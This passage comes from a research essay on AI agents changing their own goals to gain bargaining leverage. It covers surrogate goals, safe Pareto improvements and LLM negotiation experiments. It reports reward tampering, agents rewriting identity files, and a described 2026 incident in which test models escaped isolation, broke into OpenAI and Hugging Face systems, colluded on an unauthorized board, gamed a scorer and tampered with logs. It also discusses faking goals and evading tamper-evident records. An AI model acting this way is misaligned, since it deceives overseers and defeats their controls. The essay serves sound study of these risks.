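The surrogate goal saves Bob $150 on average and costs Alice nothing. It doesn't stop the extortion, because Alice still gets the market as often as before.

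These results depend on the agent caring equally about both threats. If it cared less about the threat to burn money and gave in only half the time, Alice would gain $100 from making it, so she would go back to the advertising threat. If it cared more and gave in 90 percent of the time, Alice would gain $260. Bob would still lose less than he does to the advertising threat, but the larger gain would attract blackmailers who would otherwise have left him alone.

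If Bob's agent reacts to both threats in exactly the same way, Alice is indifferent between them and might threaten to advertise anyway. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that Bob could make his agent less willing to give in to the advertising threat, though this would change how it treats a blackmailer who had overlooked the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that studies conflict between AI systems, suggests in its research agenda giving the threatener a small bonus for targeting the surrogate goal. For example, if Bob's agent reacted to burning $95 as it does to $100 of advertising, Alice would gain $181.50 by threatening to burn money, so she would prefer that threat.

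Bob may not know enough to set this up correctly. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is. If Alice can get the same advertising for $60, she gains $192 by threatening to advertise, and the bonus is too small to change her mind.

Alice also has to believe that the agent has the new goal, because she chooses her threat according to what she thinks it cares about. If the agent has changed but she doesn't believe it, she will threaten to advertise, and Bob is no worse off than if he had done nothing. A fake surrogate goal could be even better for Bob if Alice believed it, since the agent could let her burn her money every time. But if she saw through it, she would threaten to advertise instead.

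Once the surrogate goal is genuine, the agent has a reason to hide it, because anybody who learns about it can use it for threats. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it, and also suggests building the goal into an AI system from the start. Yudkowsky objected to the whole idea on the grounds that the agent might later want to delete the surrogate goal or protect it with a second one. Baumann replies that the agent could come to care about keeping its altered goals, although he isn't sure how to build such a commitment.

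### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals belong to a wider class of changes that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer named safe Pareto improvements in 2022. In their model, people (the principals) send delegates to play a game for them and can't assign probabilities to what the delegates will do, but they can tell the delegates to play a modified game, with some actions removed and different payoffs. The modified game is a safe Pareto improvement if, measured by their real payoffs, every principal is certain to do at least as well as they would have done in the original game, and at least one may do better.

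DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, extend the definition to any change in how the parties bargain. Let $p$ stand for the strategies they would otherwise use, $f(p)$ for the changed strategies, and $U_i$ for party $i$'s payoff. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if

$$U_i\big(f(p)\big) \ge U_i(p) \quad \text{for every party } i \text{ and every } p,$$

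and if at least one party does strictly better for some $p$. For example, two countries about to fight over some territory could hold a lottery instead, in which each has the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war. Neither has to give up its claim, and nobody dies.

Bob's surrogate goal also fits the definition, as long as his agent treats the two threats alike and Alice switches to burning money. Whether the agent gives in 70 percent of the time or 20 percent, Alice gains as much as before and Bob never loses more. Because the two don't have to agree on what would be fair, agents that disagree about whether to use the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution could keep their own standards and still limit the damage when they clash.

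### When cheaper conflict leads to more of it

The definition compares outcomes for a given $p$, but the agents may choose a different $p$ once conflict is less costly. The population in which some agents insist on $80 of every $100 settles at 60 percent insistent agents, with everybody earning $32 on average. Now suppose that two insistent agents get $10 each when they clash, instead of nothing. With a fraction $f$ of insistent agents, the two types earn the same if

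$$80(1-f) + 10f = 20f + 50(1-f),$$

which gives $f = 0.75$. Everybody now earns only $27.50. Each clash does less harm, but clashes are more common and fewer pairs split the money evenly.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if taking part doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. It is considering two ways to make this condition precise. Under participation independence, A demands the same amount whether or not B takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, A demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that B wouldn't take part. A's demands can meet the first condition but not the second. For instance, A might demand 60 percent whether or not B takes part, but only because it expected a safe Pareto improvement to soften any conflict. If it had known that B wouldn't take part, it would have demanded 50 percent.

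### Renegotiation

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask when each agent would choose a safe Pareto improvement for its own benefit. They consider agents that act through programs able to read each other's code. A renegotiation program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it bargains as it would have anyway.
2. If the other program does renegotiate, it works out what would happen if both bargained in their usual way.
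3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, it carries out the improvement. Otherwise, it accepts the usual outcome.

If the programs propose different improvements, they face a new bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set. They argue that each agent can safely add fallbacks to its program's set if these give the other side no more than that side's worst efficient outcome would. When the two sides are simply dividing something, that outcome is the other side conceding everything. The other side then gains nothing by provoking a clash to get the fallback.

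If both agents reason this way, each is guaranteed at least as much as it would get in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a plain-language account of the result, illustrates this with two countries that can divide territory worth 100 units or fight a war that costs each of them 50. The worst efficient outcome for a country is to concede all the territory and get zero, so the guarantee spares each country the loss of 50. The theory guarantees nothing better, because a country might be so confident of getting its favorite outcome that it won't agree to anything less.

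The guarantee is worthless to two agents that both insist on $80 of the $100, since each gets nothing without a deal and would also get nothing by conceding everything. It would be valuable if A could spend $10 to make B lose $60, because renegotiation would spare A the $10 and B the $60.

The result relies on strong assumptions. The agents must commit simultaneously, without influencing each other's choices, and it must be common knowledge that every commitment is credible. They must also know each other's payoffs and options. Each agent must believe that the others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. An agent might demand more from anyone that looks willing to renegotiate, although such punishment would seem pointless if the punisher also loses by it.

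If A rewrites itself before B has chosen a policy, the first assumption fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three authors worked, says unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't need simultaneous commitments, but this still needs checking. The Center also says that one of the paper's algorithms needs repair because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. Making the offer conditional seems likely to fix this, but the Center hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

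### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its directory. In one version it threatens to spread damaging rumors about his restaurant, and in another it threatens to burn an equivalent amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas, to check that the models weren't giving in to every threat.

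Some models tended to refuse every threat, which would have made equal treatment trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as frequently as to real ones. The researchers therefore first had to prompt the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore ineffective ones.

They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompt:** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
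- **Fine-tuning:** They trained the model further on examples of the responses they wanted.
- **Three steps:** One prompt asked whether anybody was threatening to burn their own money, and a second translated any such threat into an ordinary one. A third prompt asked for a response to the translated threat, without mentioning surrogate goals.
- **Three steps with a trained translator:** They used the same procedure but fine-tuned a model for the translation.

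The models were old by the time the paper appeared in April 2026. They included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in versions from November 2023, and Claude 3 Opus from March 2024. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. The results show that fairly weak models could do the task, but are poor evidence of how current models would behave without these methods.

To measure the match, the researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and counted how often the model gave in. They took the squared difference between its rate for the surrogate threat and its original rate for the ordinary one, then averaged this over the scenarios. Even if a model's true rate is 50% for both threats, chance makes the squared difference between two sets of 20 responses average 0.025. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this noise, so scores could fall below zero.

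Fine-tuning gave the closest match, with the three-step method slightly behind and the simple prompt much worse. With GPT-3.5, however, the three-step method produced usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to translate the threat. Fine-tuning worked better on GPT-3.5's own responses than on those from the more capable GPT-4.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. Like fine-tuning, it left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, such as an accident or an art performance. In these scenarios, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by slightly over 5 points when models could reason before answering, and by over 10 points when they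 couldn't. Fine-tuning, the method with the best match, changed them by about 9 points.

Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4 did as well with this prompt as before, but it became far more likely to refuse when asked whether it agreed with statements about values and goals.

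Small mismatches could matter a great deal to a threatener. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a true squared error of 0.001 would mean a gap of about 3 percentage points. If Bob's agent gave in to threats to burn money 67 percent of the time instead of 70, Alice would gain $168 instead of $180 and would go back to advertising. To prevent this, the agent would have to respond to burning about $64 as it does to $100 of advertising.

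The experiments tested only the target's side of the bargain, so they don't show whether a threatener would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and switch threats. The models were also limited to giving in or refusing, whereas a real business might answer negative advertising with a positive campaign. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Dreading green paperclips

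Suppose that a paperclip maximizer comes to dread green paperclips. A blackmailer that had planned to melt some of its paperclips could now threaten to make green ones instead. A green paperclip is still a paperclip, so the maximizer would gain by its baseline preferences if the blackmailer carried out the threat. Bob, by contrast, is neither better nor worse off when Alice burns her money than if she had kept it.

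Baumann thinks surrogate goals of this kind, where the threatened outcome is good by the agent's original standard, could turn terrible outcomes into excellent ones. He also finds the idea especially brittle. The altered maximizer might stop harmless factories from making green paperclips. It could avoid this by disvaluing only green paperclips made to carry out a threat, but it would then have to recognize threats reliably and distinguish them from ordinary offers to trade.

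The maximizer might also adopt the same dread to make its promises more credible. If it broke its word, the other side could punish it by making a green paperclip. But unlike Bob's surrogate goal, which only redirects a power that Alice already has, this dread gives others a new power that is very easy to use, so anyone who could make a green paperclip could blackmail the maximizer. The maximizer would be safer if it dreaded only green paperclips that somebody made because it had broken a promise.

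### Ignoring only harmful alterations

The ignore rule prevents surrogate goals from working. If Alice treats Bob's agent as if it still had its baseline preferences, she expects it to dismiss a threat to burn money, so she threatens to advertise instead. Bob then loses $360 on average rather than $210. Alice gains $180 either way, so she has little reason to make an exception. A strict ignore rule would also defeat renegotiation if an agent treated programs that had adopted renegotiation as if they hadn't.

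Developers could cause a similar problem by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that such an AI might be unable to adopt a surrogate goal when it can't reach anyone to ask, and suggests an exception for surrogate goals in that situation.

A narrower rule would ignore an alteration only if it leaves the other party worse off than it would have been in dealing with the unaltered agent. Here is how the rule would treat several alterations, using the earlier examples:

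| Alteration | Other party's result without it | Result if the other party responds to it | Ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A insists on $80 | B gets $50 | B gets $20 | Yes |
| A stops being risk-averse | B gets $66.67 | B gets $50 | Yes |
| Firm 1 rewards its manager for output | Firm 2 earns 0.111 | Firm 2 earns 0.063 | Yes |
| Firm 1 makes its manager charge more | Firm 2 earns 0.444 | Firm 2 earns 0.460 | No |
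| Bob's agent adopts a surrogate goal | Alice gains $180 | Alice gains $180 | No |
| Bob's agent stops giving in to threats | Alice gains $180 | Alice gains nothing | Yes |

The narrower rule still deters A from insisting on $80, and it permits the surrogate goal. It also applies when a risk-averse A makes itself bolder, a case that a fixed limit of $50 would miss. But it allows the two firms to raise their prices at their customers' expense, because it covers only harm to the other bargaining party.

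The last row is more troubling. If Bob's agent commits to refusing all threats, Alice loses her income from blackmail, so under the rule she should ignore the commitment and keep threatening. Baumann worries that threateners would punish defenses like this one, and sees an advantage in surrogate goals because they needn't make threateners worse off. We could instead compare Alice's result with what she would have if she had never met Bob. By that standard, the agent's refusal is acceptable, but so is A's demand for $80, since B would have had nothing if they had never met.

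A better standard would start from what the other party could have got from the unaltered agent without threatening to leave it worse off than if they had never met. Under this standard, Alice is entitled to nothing from Bob, while B is still entitled to its $50. An agent following the rule would ignore A's demand and accept both of Bob's changes. Alice might not adopt this version, but an agent that mainly wants to protect itself from inflated modifications could.

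To apply the rule, B would need to know A's baseline preferences, estimate the bargain they would have led to, and work out whether A raised its demand because it expected conflict to become less harmful. Suppose A plans to adopt a surrogate goal on Tuesday. On Monday it doesn't yet care about that goal, so it can commit to a higher demand without fearing the threats that will later target the goal. The surrogate goal looks harmless by itself, so B has to judge both changes together. If A adopts the surrogate goal first, it already fears those threats when it sets its demand, and has no new reason to ask for more. This is one reason the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments.

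B could use a simpler test for changes that only add something to A's goals. If A demands no more than before and responds exactly as it used to to every action B could already take, the addition can't make B worse off. Oesterheld and colleagues could check whether the responses stayed the same because they had each model with and without the surrogate goal. B usually meets only the altered agent, so unless A can show how it behaved before the change, B can't tell a harmless addition from one that came with a tougher bargaining position.

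## What has been observed in AI agents

To do what A does in the $100 case, an AI agent would have to change its own preferences because of how it expected other agents to respond. Researchers have observed parts of this. Some agents interfere with their own reward, some rewrite the files that describe who they are and what they want, and some become more or less demanding as they deal with others. None of the studies below tests whether an agent will make itself harder to satisfy in order to win concessions.

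### Agents that can trigger their own reward

The clearest measurements of reward tampering come from small simulated worlds. In the grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, Metoyer represented each of the agent's three needs as a number $h$ between 0 and 1 and combined them into a drive:

$$D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2.$$

The agent earned reward whenever its drive, $D$, fell and lost reward whenever it rose. Each need started at 0.5, so $D$ started at 0.75. Over an episode, these rewards added up to the starting value of $D$ minus its final value, so an agent could earn at most 0.75 from its needs, however often it used the action that reset them. An agent that also finished the task could earn at least 1.46 in total on each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked.

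The agents rarely learned to do this. Metoyer trained each version from 20 random starting points (seeds), for about two million steps each. Agents with the reset action picked up the key in 73 to 92 percent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent. In a second task, unlocking a door and picking up a ball, all 20 runs without the reset action succeeded and none of the 20 with it did, although Metoyer had predicted six successes.

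Metoyer prefers to conclude that agents with the button failed to learn the task, which is a more cautious claim than that they learned to press the button instead. In two of the four versions of the first task, the agents pressed it less often than an agent choosing at random among its seven actions, which would press it on 14 percent of steps.

Charging for each press fixed the problem:

| Charge per press | Runs that solved the task, out of 20 | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
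|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |

In these runs, each need grew by 1/160 per step. If nothing else relieved the needs, an agent that pressed the button 16 steps after its last press would gain $3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.03$. This gain is more than a charge of 0.01 but less than a charge of 0.1. Metoyer had wrongly expected the agents to keep tampering at 0.1.

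The needs were meant to help the agents learn. Without the reset action, all 20 runs with the needs solved the first task, compared with 11 of 20 when finishing was the only source of reward. With a free reset action, which let the agents trigger the extra reward themselves, only 1 of 20 runs solved it, fewer than with no extra reward.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, then tested whether a reward found by trial and error would hold up better than one designed by hand. Two search methods each tried 120 candidate rewards, which differed in how they scored seeing something new, picking things up, dropping them, and opening doors or boxes. Metoyer trained new agents on the key-and-door task using the winning reward from one search. The agents solved the task in 20 of 20 runs without a reset action and in 4 of 20 with one.

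The agents' success rate, averaged over all of training, fell from 83 percent to 14 percent. Agents rewarded only for finishing succeeded 29 percent of the time, although Metoyer trained them from different seeds. The search for rewards had never included a reset action, so it could not select for rewards that would withstand one.

Both studies used simple agents that learned from scratch. The agents weren't tampering to gain an advantage over anybody, so an ignore rule couldn't have deterred them.

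### Language models and the scorer

Metoyer cites three results on language models. Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained in environments with exploitable rewards can go on to tamper with their own reward. Africa and Ting observed grade inflation when the grades that models gave themselves determined their reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained language-model agents in text versions of grid worlds designed to test safety, and found that training locked the agents into locally rewarding strategies before they had discovered safer ones.

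A much larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards. It attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable model used only for internal research.

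In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents had been trying to do. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. noze's company blog post about their report, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, gives METR's main figures. About 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

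METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scorer accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

The agents coordinated around a reward process, and at least part of what they did was attempted reward tampering. None of it required an agent to change its preferences, since it could have preferred the same high score throughout. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without needing it to concede anything, so they weren't bargaining with it.

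The incident is still relevant to some of the remedies for altered preferences. Strategy-proof rules don't protect against collusion, and in this case hundreds of agents worked together without permission. noze also reports that 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined were fake. If agents can falsify records of what they did, B would be unwise to rely on A's account of when and why its preferences changed.

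### Agents that rewrite their own identity files

The best example of agents changing their own stored goals comes from an experiment outside the laboratory. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six language-model agents internet access, a memory and a limited budget, and let them run for about twelve weeks. The researchers counted an agent as dead if it ran out of money. The agents had no assigned task. Each could rewrite its own SOUL and IDENTITY files, which the software loaded every time it activated the agent.

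One agent's software was waking it every five minutes, even overnight, and the agent was using most of its daily budget to wake up and go back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its SOUL file around a message to its future self: "To the next self who wakes up: good morning. Start reading here."

The agent, sami, wrote the new description of itself without being told what to write. The text was about staying the same agent from one session to the next, and it made no demands on anyone else. Masumori and colleagues regard it as evidence that a threat to an agent's survival can change how the agent describes itself, but not as proof of a stable identity. They didn't test whether the new description changed what sami would accept in a deal, so we can't tell whether its preferences had changed or only its account of them.

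The researchers also influenced the agents in ways that make the results harder to interpret:

- The original software told each agent that it had no independent goals and shouldn't seek to preserve itself or acquire resources. The researchers removed this instruction and told the agents that they were "artificial life".
- They relabeled the transcripts the agents read, so that "Assistant" and "User" became "Self" and "Other".
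- A background process looked for patterns in each agent's memories and suggested edits to its SOUL and IDENTITY files.
- The agents could find out that they were part of an experiment on artificial life, and several of them discussed the research.

The agents became much more likely to act without prompting after the first two changes. Masumori and colleagues think the changes probably caused much of the increase, but they can't separate that effect from what the agents would have done anyway. In the period they describe, they didn't see the agents try to seize resources or escape their controls.

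The agents began signing hashes of each other's memories to prove that they were running on their own. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. Signed hashes could also be useful in a bargain. If agent B had a signed hash of agent A's goal file from last month, it could check whether the file had changed since then, though not what had changed or why. The agents weren't negotiating when they came up with this, but it is a small step towards a provenance record.

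An agent may also write down a goal because another agent persuaded it to. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. The researchers instructed one agent to promote an idea, such as whale protection or AI dominance over humans, and allowed it only to send messages. Before the end, the agents received a warning that their working memory was about to be wiped, and they could save notes in a file. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly advocated the idea.

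In one run, several copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 took up the cause of whales and started a project to preserve whale sounds. Harmful ideas generally spread less well. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were susceptible to the idea of AI dominance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were immune. A short warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely.

These agents edited their own memories, but the goals they adopted came from the experimenters, who had bred the messages to spread. Adopting the goals didn't help the agents with their original task. In a negotiation, B might similarly talk A into recording a lower minimum, to A's disadvantage. Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't test bargaining, but their warning might protect A there too.

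### Shifts that come from dealing with others

Experience made many language models less demanding when they bargained in groups. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had eight agents negotiate over a number for six rounds. Some were assigned to raise it and the others to lower it. In each round, every agent proposed a value and rated the others' proposals, and the proposals and ratings determined how the number moved. The researchers counted a violation whenever an agent failed to push in its assigned direction.

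Agents broke their roles most often when one side outnumbered the other by seven to one, because agents on the smaller side tended to shift towards the majority. With the GPT models, violations rose faster from around the third round. The researchers also trained a version of the small model Qwen3-4B to keep to its role, and it rarely broke that role in any round.

The experiment's scoring may partly explain this. After each round, an agent learned how far the number had moved towards its own proposal. Suppose the number was 100, and an agent that was supposed to raise it proposed 110. If the number fell to 95, the agent scored $-0.5$. If it had proposed 90, the same fall would have given it $+0.5$. The score therefore rewarded agents for joining the winning side, even when that meant abandoning their role. Han and colleagues also point to frequent negative scores on the smaller side, and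 add that the agents' written comments helped spread the majority's view.

The agents' proposals changed along with the record of earlier rounds in their prompts, though the agents couldn't edit their weights or roles. They may have changed their tactics while keeping the same preferences. Either way, they made concessions, which is the opposite of an inflated modification.

Another experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that the direction of such shifts depends on what succeeds early. Eight agents chose whether to collude over three rounds. In one version, colluders gained 20 percent of their capital if at least four agents colluded and lost 20 percent otherwise. Training against collusion reduced the initial rate of collusion in this version from 77 percent to 36 percent. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion spread in later rounds, even among the trained agents. When six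 or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion declined. If excessive demands spread in the same way, a few partners that gave in early could encourage many more demands.

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to agents with editable preferences. It simulated 100 agents that needed both sugar and spice to survive. Each was better suited to living on one than the other, so they had to trade. Each agent kept written rules, beliefs about trust and fairness, and a number for its moral outlook, from $-1$ (pure self-interest) to $+1$ (pure altruism). After each encounter, it could revise the rules and beliefs and move the number by up to 0.1, depending on how fair the encounter had seemed.

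The researchers told every agent to exploit the others and started them all at $-0.8$. They compared a population of ordinary Qwen3-14B models with copies that they had trained to cooperate in a different game:

| | Ordinary models | Trained to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Deaths from old age instead of starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average wealth at death | 47.5 | 144.6 |
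| Average change in moral outlook | +0.002 | +0.046 |

The ordinary agents did badly when they all tried to exploit each other, much as A and B do when both insist on $80. Unlike A and B, these agents could also agree to a trade and then break the agreement.

The last row matters more for B. Both populations ended with an average outlook close to $-0.8$, although one traded more than four times as successfully as the other. The difference came from training, which had changed the models' weights. If B had looked only at the average outlook, it would have thought the two kinds of agent were nearly the same.

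The agents in this experiment changed their own stored preferences while dealing with others. However, they did so because Hsing and colleagues asked them to reflect on each encounter, and they judged how fair the last one had been. The researchers didn't test whether an agent would adopt a harsher outlook to get more from its next partner.

### Do language models give way to stubborn negotiators?

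A's plan works only if the other side concedes. Price negotiation experiments offer some evidence of whether language models concede, although most varied what the agents said or how they behaved rather than the least they would accept.

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, tested three Gemini models as buyers of a camera. They changed the seller's opening price and, in a third version, let the buyer make the first offer. The average prices paid were:

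| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer makes the first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

The seller earned between $5.40 and $14.80 more when it opened $30 higher. Two of the three buyers paid the least when they made the first offer. The models tested are now old, and the prices don't reflect what a seller loses when a high opening price ends the talks.

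A seller that asks for $550 may still be willing to accept much less, so a high opening price resembles a faked modification more than a genuine one. If B's offers track A's opening demand, A can gain without changing its preferences.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) provides similar evidence from newer language models. The models negotiated over several issues at once, and each side cared more about some issues than others. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on how much each side valued each issue. If that holds more widely, an agent that rewrote its preferences but opened with the same offer might get a similar result.

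The same experiments raise doubts about how B would use its information. When the researchers gave one model the other side's preferences, its reasoning reflected them accurately and early, but the model didn't reliably get a better deal. It often conceded on issues that mattered to the other side without securing enough on its own priorities. Sellers were more accommodating than buyers overall. Requiring the models to request something specific in return for each concession made individual offers look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

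This could help A, since a B that can see A's new preferences might accommodate them without getting much back. It is also a problem for the theory, which assumes that B concedes $80 because it has worked out that refusing would leave it with nothing. A model that is accommodating in general might also concede to an unaltered A, in which case A would gain little by altering itself. The experiments didn't include an agent with a fixed minimum that its opponent knew about, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

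Refusing to concede can also backfire. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) describes a negotiation in which the seller would have profited from any price above 30.9 and the buyer from any price below 51.6. The seller, GPT-4o-mini, opened at 90, refused to lower its price, and ended the talks after a single counteroffer. They lost a deal worth a combined 20.7. An A that insists on $80 loses the deal in the same way when B has a good alternative, but the seller here had no alternative of its own and would really have been better off accepting a lower price.

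Other agents in *TERMS-Bench* also started high and held their position, but they defended it by appealing to value and fairness and kept track of each side's concessions. Some models stayed friendly but gradually moved towards the number the other side had named, so a stubborn agent's success probably depends a great deal on which model it bargains with.

An early attempt to assign stubborn personalities also produced little benefit. In *AgreeMate* (2024), models told to be aggressive repeated themselves and haggled in tiny steps. In one negotiation, a buyer and a seller went back and forth between $8.50 and $8.95. Negotiations went more smoothly when the agents were passive. The models were very small, with about three billion parameters, and may have struggled with negotiation in general.

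### What a direct test would look like

None of these experiments let an agent raise its own minimum before a negotiation and then showed the change to the other side. Oesterheld and colleagues gave language models a surrogate goal, but the researchers chose the goal and didn't test how a threatener would respond.

An experiment could test more directly whether an agent changes its goals to gain leverage. Two language-model agents would negotiate how to split $100, and one of them could edit its own goal file beforehand. The other agent would be able to read the file in half of the negotiations, and the first agent would know which ones before editing. If the first agent raised the minimum share it would accept only when the other agent would see the file, this would be good evidence that it was seeking leverage. If it raised the minimum equally often in both cases, a habit from training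 would be a more likely explanation.

The researchers would also have to check that the change was genuine. In some negotiations, they could have the other side offer $50 and refuse to go higher. An agent that had written "minimum share: 80" in its file but took the $50 would only have been bluffing. The researchers would also need to judge the agent's success by its baseline preferences, which here means in dollars.

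If the instructions explained that a higher minimum might win a better deal, an agent that raised its minimum might only be following that suggestion. If they didn't mention the goal file, the agent might never think of editing it. Researchers could first tell the agent only where the file is and that it may edit the file, then add hints one at a time to see how much encouragement it needs.

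## Detecting alterations and limiting the power to make them

A wants B to see that it will refuse anything under $80, so B can easily detect the demand. B still has to find out whether the demand is new, because agent C, which has always needed $80, bargains in exactly the same way.

### How accurate B has to be

Suppose B recognizes a genuine alteration with probability $d$ and applies the ignore rule whenever it does. A gets nothing if B recognizes the change and $80 if B misses it, so the change pays only if

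$$80(1-d) > 50, \quad\text{that is, if } d < 0.375.$$

B can therefore miss five out of eight alterations and still deter A. But A might demand more. To deter a demand for $x$ dollars, B has to recognize at least a fraction $1 - 50/x$ of alterations, which is 44 percent for a demand of $90 and just under half for $99. If B recognizes half of them, no demand below $100 is worth making.

Faked alterations are harder to deter. When B catches an A that is only pretending, A takes the $50 it would have had anyway, so it gains on average unless B catches every fake. B needs a further penalty of $F$ dollars for those it catches, where

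$$80(1-d) + (50-F)\,d \le 50, \quad\text{so}\quad F \ge \frac{30(1-d)}{d}.$$

At $d = 0.375$ the penalty has to be $50, which leaves A with nothing. At $d = 0.9$ it only has to be $3.33. B could punish A by ending the talks, but then B would also lose its own $50. It would be cheaper for both agents to pay a deposit beforehand and forfeit it if they cheat.

B also has to avoid false alarms. Suppose 100 of the next 1,000 agents B meets are like C, and the other 900 would alter themselves if B didn't deter them. Whenever B mistakes an agent like C for an altered one, B offers $50 and the agent leaves, so the agent loses $80 and B loses $20. If B makes this mistake 5 percent of the time, it ruins five deals worth $500 in total. B's share of that loss is only $100, while deterring the other 900 agents saves it $27,000, so B has little reason to test more carefully.

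If the test deters everyone it should, every agent that still demands $80 is like C, so every alarm is false. B may then be tempted to stop checking, and if A finds out, it can profit from altering itself again.

### Signed records of an agent's goals

The most direct evidence would be a provenance record, a trustworthy history of what an agent's preferences were and when, by whom and why they changed. One way to build it is to add an entry to a log whenever the goal file changes. Each entry gives the date, the author of the change and a hash of the new file, along with the hash of the previous entry:

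$$h_n = H(\text{entry}_n,\ h_{n-1}).$$

Here $H$ is the hash function. If somebody rewrites an old entry, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. Anyone who saved the latest hash beforehand can then tell that the log was altered.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that stores such hashes on a blockchain, so that outsiders can check a log without trusting the company that runs the agent. The system encrypts the log's contents by default and lets the owner disclose single events. So A's owner could show when the $80 minimum first appeared without revealing the rest of A's business. *MutMem* (2026) describes a similar system for memory, which signs a record of the old and new values whenever the weight that governs how an agent retrieves a memory changes.

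According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most ordinary AI agents keep their records in a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The paper recommends letting only the underlying software write to the log, and storing the log where entries can be added but not changed.

Even a perfect log covers only the events that reach it. *Agent Flight Recorder* guarantees that nobody has altered the recorded events, but not that the system recorded every event. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident system, adds that outsiders must still trust the software that captures the events, and that the log covers an agent's observable actions but not its reasoning. A's owner could therefore keep a second goal file that the recorder doesn't monitor, or raise A's minimum through further training.

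Signatures may also become forgeable while the records they protect are still useful. Thezvi's blog post *AI #197* reports that in December 2026, US agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Anyone able to forge an old signature could forge an agent's history, unless a third party had stored the record's hash at the time.

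### Why the goal file isn't enough

A complete and honest history of A's goal file could also mislead B. In Tallam's experiment, about two-thirds of a shift in an agent's behavior remained after Tallam restored its original self-description but kept its memories. The second model also scored how well the agent's answers fitted the self-description it was using at the time. The score was 7.0 before the edit and while it was in place, but 3.6 after the restoration, so the restored file no longer described the agent well.

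Tallam then ran a larger pilot with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and measuring how far the meaning of the answers had moved from the originals. Restoring the description left 78 percent of the shift in one model and 80 percent in the other. This doesn't prove that memory caused the remaining shift, because the memories were 50 general technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks, and almost any change to what a model reads can change its answers. To test whether memory was responsible, Tallam would have needed a version that restored the description and also cleared the memory.

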